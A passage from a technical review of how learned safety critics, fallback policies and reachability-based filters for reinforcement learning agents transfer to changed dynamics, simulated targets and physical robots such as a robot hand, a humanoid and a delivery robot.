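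While learning to walk faster, the robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often without the critic. Training in the target environment took 500,000 steps, and an episode lasts at most 500, so there were at least 1,000 episodes. If the percentages are shares of episodes, the robot fell 50 or more times with SQRL and 150 or more times without the critic. A physical robot might not survive even 50 falls. In the navigation task, every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with falls in 1% of cases.

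The critic also made learning steadier. Without it, the agent's reward occasionally collapsed, mainly because the agent tried new policies that failed and ended the episode early. When failure ends an episode, avoiding it gives the agent more time to learn the task.

The result was less favorable on the cube task, where SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods but turned it less successfully than plain soft actor-critic. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the safety policy can be too cautious on this task. Part of the reason may be that the critic had learned from quarter turns but had to evaluate cube positions well beyond them.

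Srinivasan and colleagues do not report how many training runs they used, so it is hard to tell how much of these results is due to chance. Each of these experiments also made only a modest change to one known quantity, but in the supplement they randomized the foot friction and the masses of the robot's body and legs. They present this as a step towards moving from a simulator to a real robot, which they had not yet tried.

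### What recorded failures are worth

In Recovery RL, which appeared the same year, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected failures in the same environment where the agent later learned its task, so the dynamics never changed. Their experiments therefore show how much it helps to know about failures in advance, but provide little evidence about whether that knowledge remains useful in a different environment.

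Four of the six simulated tasks involve navigation. In two of them, the agent steers a point past obstacles. In the other two, it steers the point through a maze, with its coordinates as input in one task and camera images in the other. In the remaining two tasks, a gripper has to pull a red block out from among others without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. The harder version adds a second arm that moves in and out of the workspace.

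To produce failures, the researchers steered the agent into obstacles in the navigation tasks. In the block tasks, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added noise to its movements once it was close. Neither method required information about the agent's later task.

They compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent, an agent that pays a fixed penalty for each failure, and four methods that used the same pre-trained critic in other ways, including SQRL. Each method had ten runs per task. The measure of success was:

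(task successes + 1) / (failures + 1)

By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. When failures are rare, though, a few more or fewer can change the ratio by a large factor. An agent with 100 successes and no failures scores 101, and a single failure halves that to 50.5. In successes alone, Recovery RL usually matched or beat the other methods, except in the task with the moving arm.

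A more practical problem with the comparison is that Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximize this ratio, which means trying out settings in the environment where failures are supposed to be harmful. The best discounts for Recovery RL ranged from 0.5 to 0.85 and the best thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35, depending on the task. Someone with a fragile robot would have to guess these values or find them in a simulator.

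In the block task, Recovery RL did much worse without pre-training on recorded failures. Performance fell much less when the researchers kept the pre-training but stopped updating the critic and the fallback policy during the task. So the recordings already contained most of the safety information the agent needed, at least when the dynamics didn't change. The standard data set had 20,000 steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. If the smaller set had the same share of failures, it contained only about 18 failures.

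The recordings also help explain which failures remained. The table shows how many steps the researchers recorded for each task, how many of those steps contained a failure, and how often the fallback policy was in control when the agent later failed. The researchers built one version of this policy as a network trained to lower the failure score and another as a planner that uses a learned model of the dynamics.

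| Task | Recorded steps | With a failure | Fallback in control, network | Fallback in control, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Blocks | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Blocks, moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot, camera images | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not tested |

The higher the percentage, the more often the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late for the fallback policy to help. The critic did well with still blocks but much worse with a moving arm or camera images. In the block tasks, the planner avoided failures much better than the network, possibly because planning compensates for some of the critic's errors.

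### The surgical robot

The last row of the table comes from a physical test on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot that laboratories use for experiments. The robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only small images from an overhead camera. The arm is imprecise because cables move it, and collisions are expensive because its structure is delicate.

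The experiment used no simulator, and the robot produced its own failure data by moving its tip towards the nearest obstacle from random starting points, as in the navigation tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues then compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent and with one that used the critic only as a penalty in training. Recovery RL had a ratio of successes to failures about three times that of the next best method. It also did better in a second test, where the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone.

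Each method had only three runs. When Recovery RL failed in the obstacle task, the critic had not predicted the failure, so a better fallback policy would not have helped. The test shows that a robot can learn a useful safety function from a few hundred controlled failures on its own hardware. This approach works only where such failures do little damage, as with a slow arm and printed obstacles, and would be poorly suited to teaching a humanoid robot to use stairs.

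### Cautious adaptation

The third study from 2020, *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* by Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, changed the dynamics far more. These researchers are a different group from the one that developed FAITH. They trained an agent in a range of source environments and then placed it in a target environment that was usually outside that range. In most of the source environments, a catastrophe did not end the episode.

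Their method, CARL, doesn't transfer a safety critic. It trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and whether that state is a catastrophe. In the target environment, the agent uses these predictions to compare many possible action sequences, and carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest value of:

predicted reward − λ · predicted catastrophes

The second term is the share of networks that predict a catastrophe, summed over all steps of the sequence. For example, if two of five networks predict a crash at one step, that step adds 0.4λ to the penalty. The networks tend to disagree in an unfamiliar environment, so at least some of them are more likely to predict a catastrophe when a sequence is risky. The agent adds its new experience to the old data and keeps training the networks, so their predictions become more certain over time.

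| Task | What varies | Source environments | Target environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 2.5 |
| Driving round a corner | Car width | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075 to 0.2 |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255 to 0.029 |
| Running on two legs | Disabled joint | Other joints | Front foot |

The baseline most similar to CARL was an agent with the same kind of learned model but no caution. Two others prepared agents for new environments. One used meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly, and the other used an adversary that disturbed the agent during training. The researchers gave the meta-learning agent 1,500 times as many source episodes as CARL, and the agent trained with an adversary up to 20 times as many. Results are averages over ten runs, and in most tasks the agents had ten episodes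 to adapt.

CARL earned slightly less reward than the agent without caution within the training range, but did better outside it. With a car twice as wide as any in training, the other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode, and only CARL learned to complete the turn. It drove more slowly, swung wider, and sometimes backed up to try again. When caution was switched off but the network weights stayed the same, the car clipped the corner, so the difference came from how the agent used its predictions. In the ball task, CARL dropped the balls less often than the agent without caution at every size tested.

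However, with poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly all methods failed in every episode, and CARL's main advantage was that it kept the pole up for longer. A cautious agent that detects unfamiliar conditions can choose the action with the lowest predicted risk, but there may be no action that its model predicts to be safe.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of CARL without labels for catastrophes. It chose the action sequence with the highest average reward over the worse half of the predicted outcomes. This worked well for the longest pole but badly elsewhere, where it did not make up for the missing labels. The running robot reached a reward of about 750, compared with 1,400 for the version with labels and nearly 1,200 for the agent without any caution. In the ball task, it dropped the balls more often than the agent without caution.

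SQRL also assumes that the same failure indicator applies in both environments, which is a problem in the driving task. The same position on the road can be harmless for a narrow car and a crash for a wide one, so the set of failure positions changes even though the rule "don't touch the edge" stays the same.

### Transferring a cautious policy

Knowledge about safety can also be transferred as a policy. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) trained a "safe guide" in a source environment that had hazards but no task. The guide earned a reward for moving as far as possible at each step and had to keep its unsafe contacts below a limit. In the target environment, a new policy called the student learned to reach goals that the guide had never seen.

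The student starts each episode in control. After the first unsafe contact, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also earns extra reward for acting like the guide, and this bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the source environment remains safe in the target if the guide receives enough information to predict future costs and the target's limit is no stricter than the source's.

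The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs for each of three layouts. The easiest layout had a single hazard in a fixed place, and the hardest had eight hazards and a vase in new places every episode. Only two methods stayed within the safety limit throughout training. One was the guide with the switching rule. The other relied on an expert that already knew the target task, and its student was still unsafe when the expert stopped intervening.

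Two standard algorithms were no safer when they continued training policies from the source environment than when they started from scratch. Training on a new reward quickly makes such a policy less cautious, and nothing prevents this. In the CRAX benchmark (2026), carrying over a policy also helped in only a few environments. That policy had learned without safety constraints, and CRAX did not transfer a safety critic, so its result is not evidence against transferring one.

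The results also depended on how the guide and the student shared control. When only the guide collected data, training was safe, but the student did not learn a safe and successful policy of its own. When only the student collected data, it exceeded the limit early in training. Gradually reducing the guide's share of control did not keep the agent safe in the two harder layouts.

A weakness of the switching rule is that the guide takes over only after something unsafe has happened. This is acceptable when the limit is on the total number of unsafe contacts per episode, because the first contact is tolerable. It would not protect a robot whose first failure is a fall down the stairs. A safety critic that predicts unsafe events could trigger the switch earlier, and Yang and colleagues suggest combining their guide with such mechanisms.

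### Good and bad luck in the source environment

Each of these studies reports that prior knowledge about failures helped. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues looked more closely at when it doesn't. They kept the dynamics and failure states the same and changed only the agent's goal, so a change in dynamics or failure states could not explain any failure of transfer.

The experiments used two unstable systems, a pole on a moving cart and a drone based on the Skydio X2. Both fail if they take random actions or do nothing. The cart fails if it leaves its track or the pole tilts by more than 0.41 radians, about 23 degrees. The drone fails if it leaves a box 6 m wide and 3 m high or tilts too far. In the source environment, the researchers trained a fallback policy to keep each system stable from starting points throughout the state space, using 2 million steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the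 drone. They then froze this policy and its critics and trained a new task policy to move the cart or the drone to arbitrary positions.

In the cart experiment, the fallback policy takes over when the critics predict that it would need more than 70 steps to restabilize the system. The task policy regains control once the prediction for its own action falls to 30 steps or fewer. A critic that predicts the worst safety margin can also trigger the switch to the fallback policy when that margin gets too small.

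Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four fallback policies for the cart, identical except for the random seed, and three for the drone. They ran three agents with each policy. The baseline was an agent that learned the same goals without protection.

In their worst runs, the cart agent made 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps and the drone agent made 7 in a million. Since an episode lasts at most 500 steps, they made mistakes in at most 2.7% and 0.35% of episodes, respectively, far fewer than the baseline did. The protected cart reached its goal about 70% of the time, compared with about 98% for the baseline, partly because the filter kept it away from goals near the ends of the track. The drone reached almost as many goals as its baseline, but its results varied more between runs.

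The number of mistakes the cart made varied widely between fallback policies. With one policy, all three agents learned without a mistake, and with another the number of mistakes went above 25. Both policies came from the same code, simulator and amount of training, so random variation in the source environment determined whether the agent was safe in the target environment.

The twelve runs with the cart contain only four independent safety functions. Had the researchers trained a single fallback policy and run twelve agents with it, they might have found the method perfectly safe or rather poor, and twelve seeds would have made either result look convincing. Readers of other studies therefore need to know how often the training in the source environment was repeated, but many papers give only the total number of runs.

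With the settings above, all of the cart's mistakes happened while the fallback policy was in control. Either the switch had come too late, or the policy couldn't handle the state in which it took over. In a typical failed episode, the five critics' estimates differed sharply just before the mistake. The differences grew and shrank as control passed back and forth, because the task policy kept steering towards states that the fallback policy had seldom visited in training. So even when the dynamics stay the same, a new goal alone can take the agent to states that were poorly covered in its safety function's training.

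Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose handing control to the fallback policy as soon as the critics disagree. However, they illustrate this disagreement with a single episode and don't report how often it occurs when nothing goes wrong. If that is common, the agent would spend much of its time under the fallback policy. They also suggest using disagreement to steer training in the source environment towards neglected states, and continuing to train the fallback policy in the target environment.

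A stricter threshold also reduced mistakes. When the fallback policy took over at 30 steps instead of 70, the cart agents made no mistakes but reached few of their goals. When the thresholds for taking over and handing back were both 70, there were many mistakes. Separate thresholds gave the best compromise for the cart, but they made the drone less stable, and it was safest with equal ones. The cart also did best when the worst-margin critic was used both to train the fallback policy and to decide when to switch, while the drone made the fewest mistakes when the critic was used only to decide when to switch. Settings that work on one machine may therefore be wrong for another, even if both run the same algorithm.

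### Noise, pushes and uneven ground

In 2026, Ju and colleagues tested how well a safety critic works when the ground changes. They trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat ground. To prepare it for unexpected conditions, they varied its masses, sensor noise, motor delay and the pushes it received. They then tested it on flat and uneven ground with either frequent random errors in its actions or stronger pushes.

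Ju and colleagues compared their critic and filter with the same walking policy without a filter, and with a filter that uses a learned barrier condition and looks only one step ahead. Under action noise, the unfiltered policy soon failed almost every time, while both filters kept the robot walking in many more episodes. Under pushes, all three got worse more gradually. Their method had the highest success rate in both cases, and its lead over the unfiltered policy under action noise was larger on uneven ground.

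A filter can improve walking even if its critic makes many errors, so the experiments also measured the accuracy of the critic's predictions. They compared the critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots that learns from the start and the very end of each recorded fall. The robot was pushed on both kinds of ground.

| | Flat ground | Uneven ground |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures, Ju and colleagues | 8.0% | 17.6% |
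| Missed failures, SafeFall | 16.8% | 24.8% |
| False alarms, Ju and colleagues | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| False alarms, SafeFall | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Warning before a failure, Ju and colleagues | 30 steps | 25 steps |
| Warning before a failure, SafeFall | 12 steps | 17 steps |

On uneven ground, which was not in the critic's training, it missed more than twice as many failures and gave slightly less warning, about half a second instead of 0.6 seconds. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms. The critic became more confident that the robot was safe when it should have become more cautious, an error its ensemble was meant to prevent.

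The paper also reports an accuracy of 62% on flat ground, but a predictor that misses 8.0% of failures and raises false alarms in 7.4% of safe episodes must be right at least 92% of the time. The error rates and the accuracy therefore can't both follow the paper's definitions. Missed failures also increase for SafeFall, so the direction of the change is more believable than the exact numbers.

Of the horizons Ju and colleagues tried, 25 steps (half a second) worked best under strong pushes. With 50 steps, the robot earned less reward and in some cases fell more often. But the appendix lists a horizon of 5 steps in its settings, so it is unclear which horizon produced the main results.

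The experiments also showed that a good safety function can lead to unnecessary corrections when it scores a wrongly predicted state. One version of the filter used the simulator's standard dynamics to predict the next state, then scored that state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the prediction was sometimes wrong. In one episode, the filter predicted that the safety score would drop to about 0.5, but the state the robot reached scored close to 1, and the filter corrected actions that needed no correction. A version that scored the state and action directly avoided this problem and did better under pushes, but the version with the dynamics model did better when action noise was frequent.

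### Learning the critic beforehand or along the way

A critic trained in a source environment can be wrong in the target, so an agent might do better to learn one in the target itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* compares the two approaches in LogiCity, a simulated town on a grid. The agent has to travel from a fixed start to a fixed goal. During school hours, it must take a detour because pedestrians block the shortest route.

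A set of logical rules gives the probability that a single move is safe, based on the four neighboring cells. The agent chooses among longer courses of action, each taking it to the next junction in one direction. The critic estimates whether the agent can complete the whole course safely.

On one of the two maps, checking only the next cell isn't enough, because it gives a warning when the risk of hitting pedestrians is already 30%. At each step there, the agent has a 30% chance of repeating its last move instead of making the one it chose. If it is heading for pedestrians and tries to turn away one cell before them, it hits them with a probability of 0.3. If it first tries two cells before, it hits them only if the last move repeats twice, which has a probability of 0.3² = 0.09. At three cells, the probability is 0.027.

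On the larger map, over ten runs, an agent with a pre-trained critic had almost no violations while it learned its route. An agent that learned its critic at the same time as its route had 87% fewer violations than an unprotected agent with the same courses of action, and 83% fewer than one trained with an automatically adjusted penalty. Pre-training therefore reduced violations further, but most of the reduction did not require it.

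The conditions favored pre-training. The critic learned on the same map the agent later crossed, the rules were correct, and the sensors had no noise. The safety of going to the next junction doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, so a new task policy could not make the critic's scores outdated. In a changed town, a pre-trained critic would start with some wrong scores, which a critic that learns along the way would not have. The experiment doesn't show how much the town would have to change before learning along the way became the better choice.

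Recovery RL both pre-trains its critic and updates it during the task. The updates brought only a small gain, but the environment had not changed since pre-training. Updates should matter more when the dynamics are new, which is why CARL relies on them. However, the critic can correct an overly optimistic score only after the agent has taken the dangerous action.

### What a simulated target can show

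A simulated target environment lets researchers run experiments that would be impossible or reckless on hardware. These experiments can establish why a safety function fails, which is rarely possible from a few falls of a real robot. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained the cart's fallback policy from scratch four times, for 2 million steps each, to see how much the number of mistakes depended on that policy. Zhang and colleagues started two cars from the same state with the same network weights and switched off the caution in one of them. Ju and colleagues raised the rate of pushes step by step and kept everything else fixed.

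Simulation experiments are less useful for predicting how often a learned safety function will fail in reality. Researchers choose how the two environments differ, so they test the differences they have thought of, such as a longer pole or a rougher floor. The source and target environments also usually run on the same physics software, so a safety function that works only because the software leaves something out could still pass every test.

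Failures are also easy to recognize in a simulator, where the robot's exact position and any contact it makes are known. On the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues had to train a separate network to detect collisions from the arm's own readings, and the measured position of the arm's tip could be slightly off. A safety function trained on such labels also learns their errors, and none of the purely simulated tests include errors of this kind.

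A bad result in a simulated target environment is more informative than a good one. If a critic misses twice as many falls on simulated rough ground as in its training environment, there is little reason to expect it to do better on real ground, where its sensors are also worse. A result with no misses shows only that the critic works after one change, under otherwise ideal conditions.

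## Robot experiments: safety functions trained in simulation and used on hardware

A physical robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once, including ways that nobody has thought to test. Hardware experiments can show how much these differences matter. But trials run in real time and someone has to pick up dropped objects, so many experiments include only about ten trials per condition.

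### Where a simulator goes wrong

Contact is hard to simulate well. Physics software divides complicated shapes into simple pieces and computes the forces between them at fixed intervals. In their October 2026 robot-hand study, Chuang and colleagues modeled a wineglass as 32 such pieces and updated the forces 120 times per second. Whether a grasp holds depends on friction, which changes with dust, wear and the object's material.

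Delays also matter. On the real hand, a motor responded about 13 ms after a command, and the depth camera's images lagged by about 62 ms, long enough for an object that slips free to fall roughly 2 cm.

Sensors also fail in ways that developers must deliberately build into a simulator. Shiny surfaces interfered with both of the hand's sensing systems, so the researchers painted parts of a lightbulb black for one and covered the bulb with tape for the other. A task policy can often correct a small error at the next step, but a safety function may not be able to do so near the border of viability.

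### Fitting and randomizing the simulator

Researchers can measure some of these differences and remove them. Chuang and colleagues mounted one of the hand's motors on a pendulum and recorded 240 movements with different weights, arm lengths and controller settings. They fitted a detailed motor model to the recordings and used it for all 16 motors. To find the delays, they sent the same commands to the real and the simulated hand and shifted the recordings in time until they matched. With the delays included in the simulation, real and simulated joint angles typically differed by 0.45°, compared with 1.14° without them.

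To account for the remaining uncertainty, they randomized the simulator. Most motor parameters varied by up to 10% around the fitted values, while the friction coefficient of the fingertips ranged from 0.3 to 1.2. The simulator also varied the object's mass, pushed the object at random, moved the camera by up to 3 mm and made each joint miss 3% of its commands. Measuring a quantity first allows a narrower range, so the policy trains less on simulated robots unlike the real one.

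The randomized simulator seems to have been harder than the real setup. With motion capture and no filter, the hand dropped its object in 3.7 to 9.1% of simulated attempts, depending on the object, but in 0.7 to 2.3% of real ones. The two tests used different goals and wrist orientations, so this comparison is rough.

### Training against an adversary

Random disturbances rarely produce the worst case. Suppose a robot tips over only after 20 pushes in a row from the left. If each push is equally likely to come from either side, only about one in a million 20-push sequences tips the robot, so the safety function may never learn about this failure.

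*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains an adversary to find such sequences. The fallback policy chooses an action a to keep the worst margin large, and the adversary chooses a disturbance d to make it small, within limits set by the designer:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′) }

The two policies train together in a simulator. At run time, a filter predicts where the robot could end up if it took the proposed action and then followed the fallback policy. The filter blocks the action if some permitted disturbance could cause a failure. Hsu and colleagues tested this on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the best possible policy for comparison.

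*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to physical robots. Before the robot acts, the filter simulates a match between the fallback policy and the adversary, and rejects the proposed action if the match ends in failure. The simulation covers the full 36-dimensional dynamics of a four-legged robot. The researchers tested the filter on two types of robot by tugging at them and having them walk on terrain that the simulator did not model. The filter handled these disturbances better than the alternatives they tried.

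This protection covers only the kinds of disturbance that the designer allows the adversary to apply. Training against an adversary that can only push the robot does not prepare it for a camera that misjudges distances. Allowing a wider range of disturbances protects the robot against more of them, but also makes it guard against some that may never occur.

### 4,800 goals with a robot hand

The hand study is by far the largest of these hardware tests. The hand has to move a knife, wineglass, lightbulb or rubber duck to a series of target positions and orientations. Dropping the object counts as a failure. Chuang and colleagues trained a task policy and a safety filter for each object entirely in simulation. The filter is their version of ResSafe, which adds a learned correction to every action.

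The experiments tested two ways of locating the object. In one, motion-capture cameras around the robot track markers on the object. In the other, the hand uses a single depth camera on its wrist.

Each version ran with and without the filter, with four objects and six wrist orientations, for a total of 96 runs of 50 goals, or 4,800 goals. At 10 seconds per goal, the test took 13.3 hours, not counting time spent putting dropped objects back. For each object and orientation, every version attempted the same goals, none of which came from the training set. A goal counted as reached if the object came within 2 cm and 0.4 radians (23°) of the target. Each row for a single object covers 300 goals per condition.

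| Sensing and object | Drops, no filter | Drops, filter | Goals reached, no filter | Goals reached, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture, lightbulb | 2 | 0 | 297 | 292 |
| Motion capture, rubber duck | 7 | 2 | 291 | 262 |
| Motion capture, knife | 4 | 1 | 288 | 281 |
| Motion capture, wineglass | 3 | 1 | 266 | 263 |
| **Motion capture, all 1,200 goals** | **16** | **4** | **95.2%** | **91.5%** |
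| Depth camera, lightbulb | 3 | 0 | 284 | 278 |
| Depth camera, rubber duck | 12 | 2 | 264 | 233 |
| Depth camera, knife | 22 | 4 | 163 | 146 |
| Depth camera, wineglass | 51 | 40 | 151 | 143 |
| **Depth camera, all 1,200 goals** | **88** | **46** | **71.8%** | **66.7%** |

The reduction with motion capture is unlikely to be due to chance. If the filter had no effect and drops were independent, a split of 20 drops at least this favorable to the filter would occur only about 0.6% of the time.

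The filter reduced the number of goals reached because it gets no information about the goal and no reward for reaching it. The rubber duck accounted for most of the lost goals, with 29 of the 44 lost under motion capture and half of the 62 lost with the depth camera. The filter also changed the duck policy's actions more than those for any other object.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on what happens after a drop. In these tests, someone put the object back and the run continued. If the first drop had ended the run, the filter would have raised the average number of goals reached from 31.8 to 42.9 out of 50 with motion capture and from 17.8 to 26.0 with the depth camera.

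### Why the wineglass kept falling

With the depth camera, the filter reduced the number of times the wineglass was dropped only from 51 to 40. If the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favor would still occur about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the filter helped with the wineglass.

Chuang and colleagues suspect that the camera caused the problem. To check, they fed recorded images through the task policy's network, which also estimates the object's position and orientation, and compared the estimates with motion capture. For the duck and the lightbulb, the estimates were about as accurate as in simulation. For the wineglass, the estimated orientation was off by more than 45° in 21% of time steps on hardware, compared with 0.1% in simulation, and the median position error rose from 10 mm in simulation to 16.5 mm on hardware.

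Poor perception may explain why the wineglass fell in 17% of real attempts without the filter but in only 4.4% of simulated ones. The filter receives the same images as the task policy, so an image that causes an error in one may also cause an error in the other.

However, this is a weaker explanation for why the filter made so little difference with the wineglass. The knife's orientation was wrong by more than 45° almost as often, in 22% of time steps, yet the filter cut its drops from 22 to 4. The filter was also weak on the wineglass in simulation, where perception was good. It lowered the simulated drop rate from 6.1% to 2.5% with motion capture, but only from 4.4% to 3.5% with the depth camera. The camera version is a second network trained to imitate the motion-capture filter from depth images. For the wineglass, much of the benefit seems to have been lost in that training, before the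 filter ran on the real hand.

### The learned correction against reachability-based filters

Chuang and colleagues also compared their filter with two that use a worst-margin critic. One switches to a fallback policy when the critic predicts a failure, and the other uses a barrier condition to adjust actions smoothly. They ran this comparison only in simulation, with the rubber duck and motion capture, over 51,200 goals per setting. The table shows some of the settings.

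| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Barrier condition, moderately cautious | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Barrier condition, most cautious | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| Hard switch, cautious | 79.3% | 8.2% |
| Hard switch, most cautious | 60.6% | 5.7% |

At less cautious settings, the hard switch did not reduce drops. Chuang and colleagues suggest this may be because an object in a seemingly stable grasp can slip after a barely visible change in the finger motion, which gives a critic little warning. The learned correction changes every action slightly, so it doesn't have to detect the danger in time.

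One weakness of the comparison is that the network evaluating the learned correction had access to the simulator's exact state during training, while the worst-margin critic has to run on the robot and so had to learn from the noisier data available there.

The result also depends on the training run. The researchers trained each filter three times and kept the run that reached the most goals. Averaged over three runs, the learned correction reached only 80.4% of goals, with drops in 3.8%. That is still better than the selected run of the barrier filter, which reached 73.6% at the setting with a nearly equal drop rate. But someone who trained the correction only once could have gotten a much less useful filter than the one in the table.

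### The hand outside its training range

Three further tests on the real hand went beyond the training conditions. One used targets from a larger region, and about half or more lay outside the original one. With motion capture and the palm facing down, the hand reached 149 of 200 goals without the filter and 124 with it. It dropped the object twice both with and without the filter.

The filter did better when the arm swung the hand around while the fingers were turning an object, although the wrist had stayed still during each training episode. The hand lost the object in 8 of 40 trials without the filter and in 2 of 40 with it. In three trials, the filter kept the lightbulb from falling but also stopped it from turning.

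The third test used longer tasks, such as picking up a duck and placing it upright, or screwing a bulb into a socket until it lit up. Without the filter, 18 of 25 attempts succeeded; with it, 12 of 25 did, although the researchers had set the filter to intervene less than in the main experiment. They could not tell why fewer attempts succeeded with the filter. It had never trained on picking up an object or on a bulb held by a screw thread, so it may have corrected movements that these tasks needed.

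### A humanoid avoiding a bin

Perception was also the main problem in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, a master's thesis by Li (November 2026). A Unitree G1 humanoid robot had to walk to a target without hitting a blue bin. The filter guards against collisions by changing only the commands for walking speed and turning, while the robot's own controller keeps it upright.

Li used video recordings to reconstruct the real laboratory in a simulator, and trained a worst-margin critic and a fallback policy there. The critic treats any distance below 1 m from an obstacle as a failure. Li compared filters that used a camera, a LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) or both. The hardware tests used ten fixed arrangements of start, goal and bin. The table shows the share of runs with a collision.

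| Sensors | Simulation | Robot, before fine-tuning | Robot, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 20% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 18% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The camera filter lost most of its benefit on the real robot, while the LiDAR filter came closer to its simulated result. A LiDAR measures the distance to the bin directly, but the camera filter infers it from the image. Real images differ from rendered ones even in a reconstruction of the same room. Li also tested versions with a world model, which made little difference. On the robot, they had one fewer collision with LiDAR before fine-tuning and one fewer with the camera afterwards.

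Li fine-tuned the critic and the fallback policy on 157 recorded walks in which he steered the robot by remote control. Failure here means coming within 1 m of an obstacle, so an operator can record failures without hitting anything. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a supervised stage between simulator and deployment.

The 1 m margin also acted as a buffer. With the fine-tuned filter that used both sensors, the robot's center came within 0.68 m of the bin's center on average, so the robot often violated the training constraint but still avoided a collision in nine of ten runs.

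It is unclear how the robot would have done without a filter. The thesis lists ten collisions in ten runs, but gives no walking speed for them and says only that the robot "was expected to collide". It also gives the minimum distance to the bin's center as exactly zero, which is impossible for a solid bin with a radius of 25 cm. These figures look assumed rather than measured, although the thesis does plot one path without a filter. In simulation, where the unfiltered results do look measured, the robot collided in 49% of runs.

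### When the barrier value went negative

A robot tested for an October 2026 dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* by Derajić (2026), had a safety function that did not come from an agent's failures. Derajić used a conventional solver to compute the worst future margin for 20,000 small maps, and then trained a network to predict it for new maps. This was feasible because the model of the robot has only three state variables, its position and its heading. The safety function has the form:

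safety value = distance to the nearest obstacle − learned correction

Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from a wall and driving straight at it at a constant 1 m/s. In the dissertation's model it needs 2 m to turn away, so its worst future margin is −0.5 m, and the correction should be 2 m. The correction is never negative, so even if the network is wrong, the value inside a detected obstacle can't be positive. This doesn't rule out collisions, because the network may still underestimate how much room the robot needs to turn.

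Derajić tested the filter on a real delivery robot, without fine-tuning, in ten random arrangements of static obstacles. The robot's ordinary planner, which checks only distances to obstacles along the planned path, succeeded in two. It planned only one second ahead, which was too short because the robot needs two seconds of travel to turn away from a wall. With the filter, the same planner succeeded in all ten. A planner that used learned reachability values for the end of each planned path, but no filter, succeeded in seven.

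A second version of the filter, which predicted the safety value directly instead of subtracting a correction from the distance, also succeeded in all ten. The hardware test therefore supports using computed reachability values, but not the subtraction formula in particular.

In one of the arrangements, the safety value fell slightly below zero several times without a collision. If the value had been exact, the robot would have been in an unviable state. Derajić suggests that the robot may not have behaved quite like its model, or that the measurements were noisy. The safety function also treats obstacles as larger than they are, so the robot can enter the forbidden zone without touching anything. The filter soon brought the value back above zero, but the theoretical guarantee for an exact function doesn't apply while the value is negative, so safety then depended on the extra clearance around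 obstacles. A similar dip occurred when the robot drove among pedestrians with a filter for moving obstacles.

Derajić tested unfamiliar conditions more systematically in simulation. A filter for a small drone had been trained on cylindrical obstacles with a radius of 0.5 m. When the radii ranged from 0.2 to 1 m, its success rate fell only from 91.5% to 90.5%, with 200 runs per condition. The success rate of a hand-designed barrier function fell from 58.5% to 45%. Obstacle size probably mattered so little to the learned filter because it receives a new map as the drone moves.

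### Filters for unfamiliar controllers and failures

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) also gives its safety function information about current conditions, in the form of LiDAR measurements and an estimate of how strongly unmodeled effects are disturbing the robot. The network predicts the reachability value for those conditions. The researchers used the filter on a four-legged Unitree Go1 with several walking controllers and in environments for which they had not specifically trained it. By contrast, each of the robot hand's filters works with one object and one task policy. The Go1's filter can work with many controllers because it only has to steer the robot past obstacles, whereas the hand's filters have to predict how an object will slip between 16 moving joints.

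Distance sensors are of little help when the failure is a spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained their critic inside a world model learned from camera images and tested the method on a Franka robot arm. The filter was meant to keep the arm from spilling the contents of a bag, whether a learned policy or a person was controlling it. Engineers didn't have to write physical equations for the bag. A world model trained on recordings from the real robot also avoids the gap between simulated and real images, but the recordings limit what it covers.

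### Learning on the robot under a fallback policy

The robots in the studies above mostly run finished policies. The task policy can also learn on the robot itself while a fallback policy protects the robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this with a four-legged robot that learned to use an energy-efficient gait, walk with its feet close together, and balance on two legs. The fallback policy takes over when the robot is about to leave a set of safe states, and returns control once it predicts no further danger.

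The real robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of training. In simulation, the method led to about half as many falls as the other methods tested. Those methods were compared only in simulation, so it is unknown how often the real robot would have fallen without protection.

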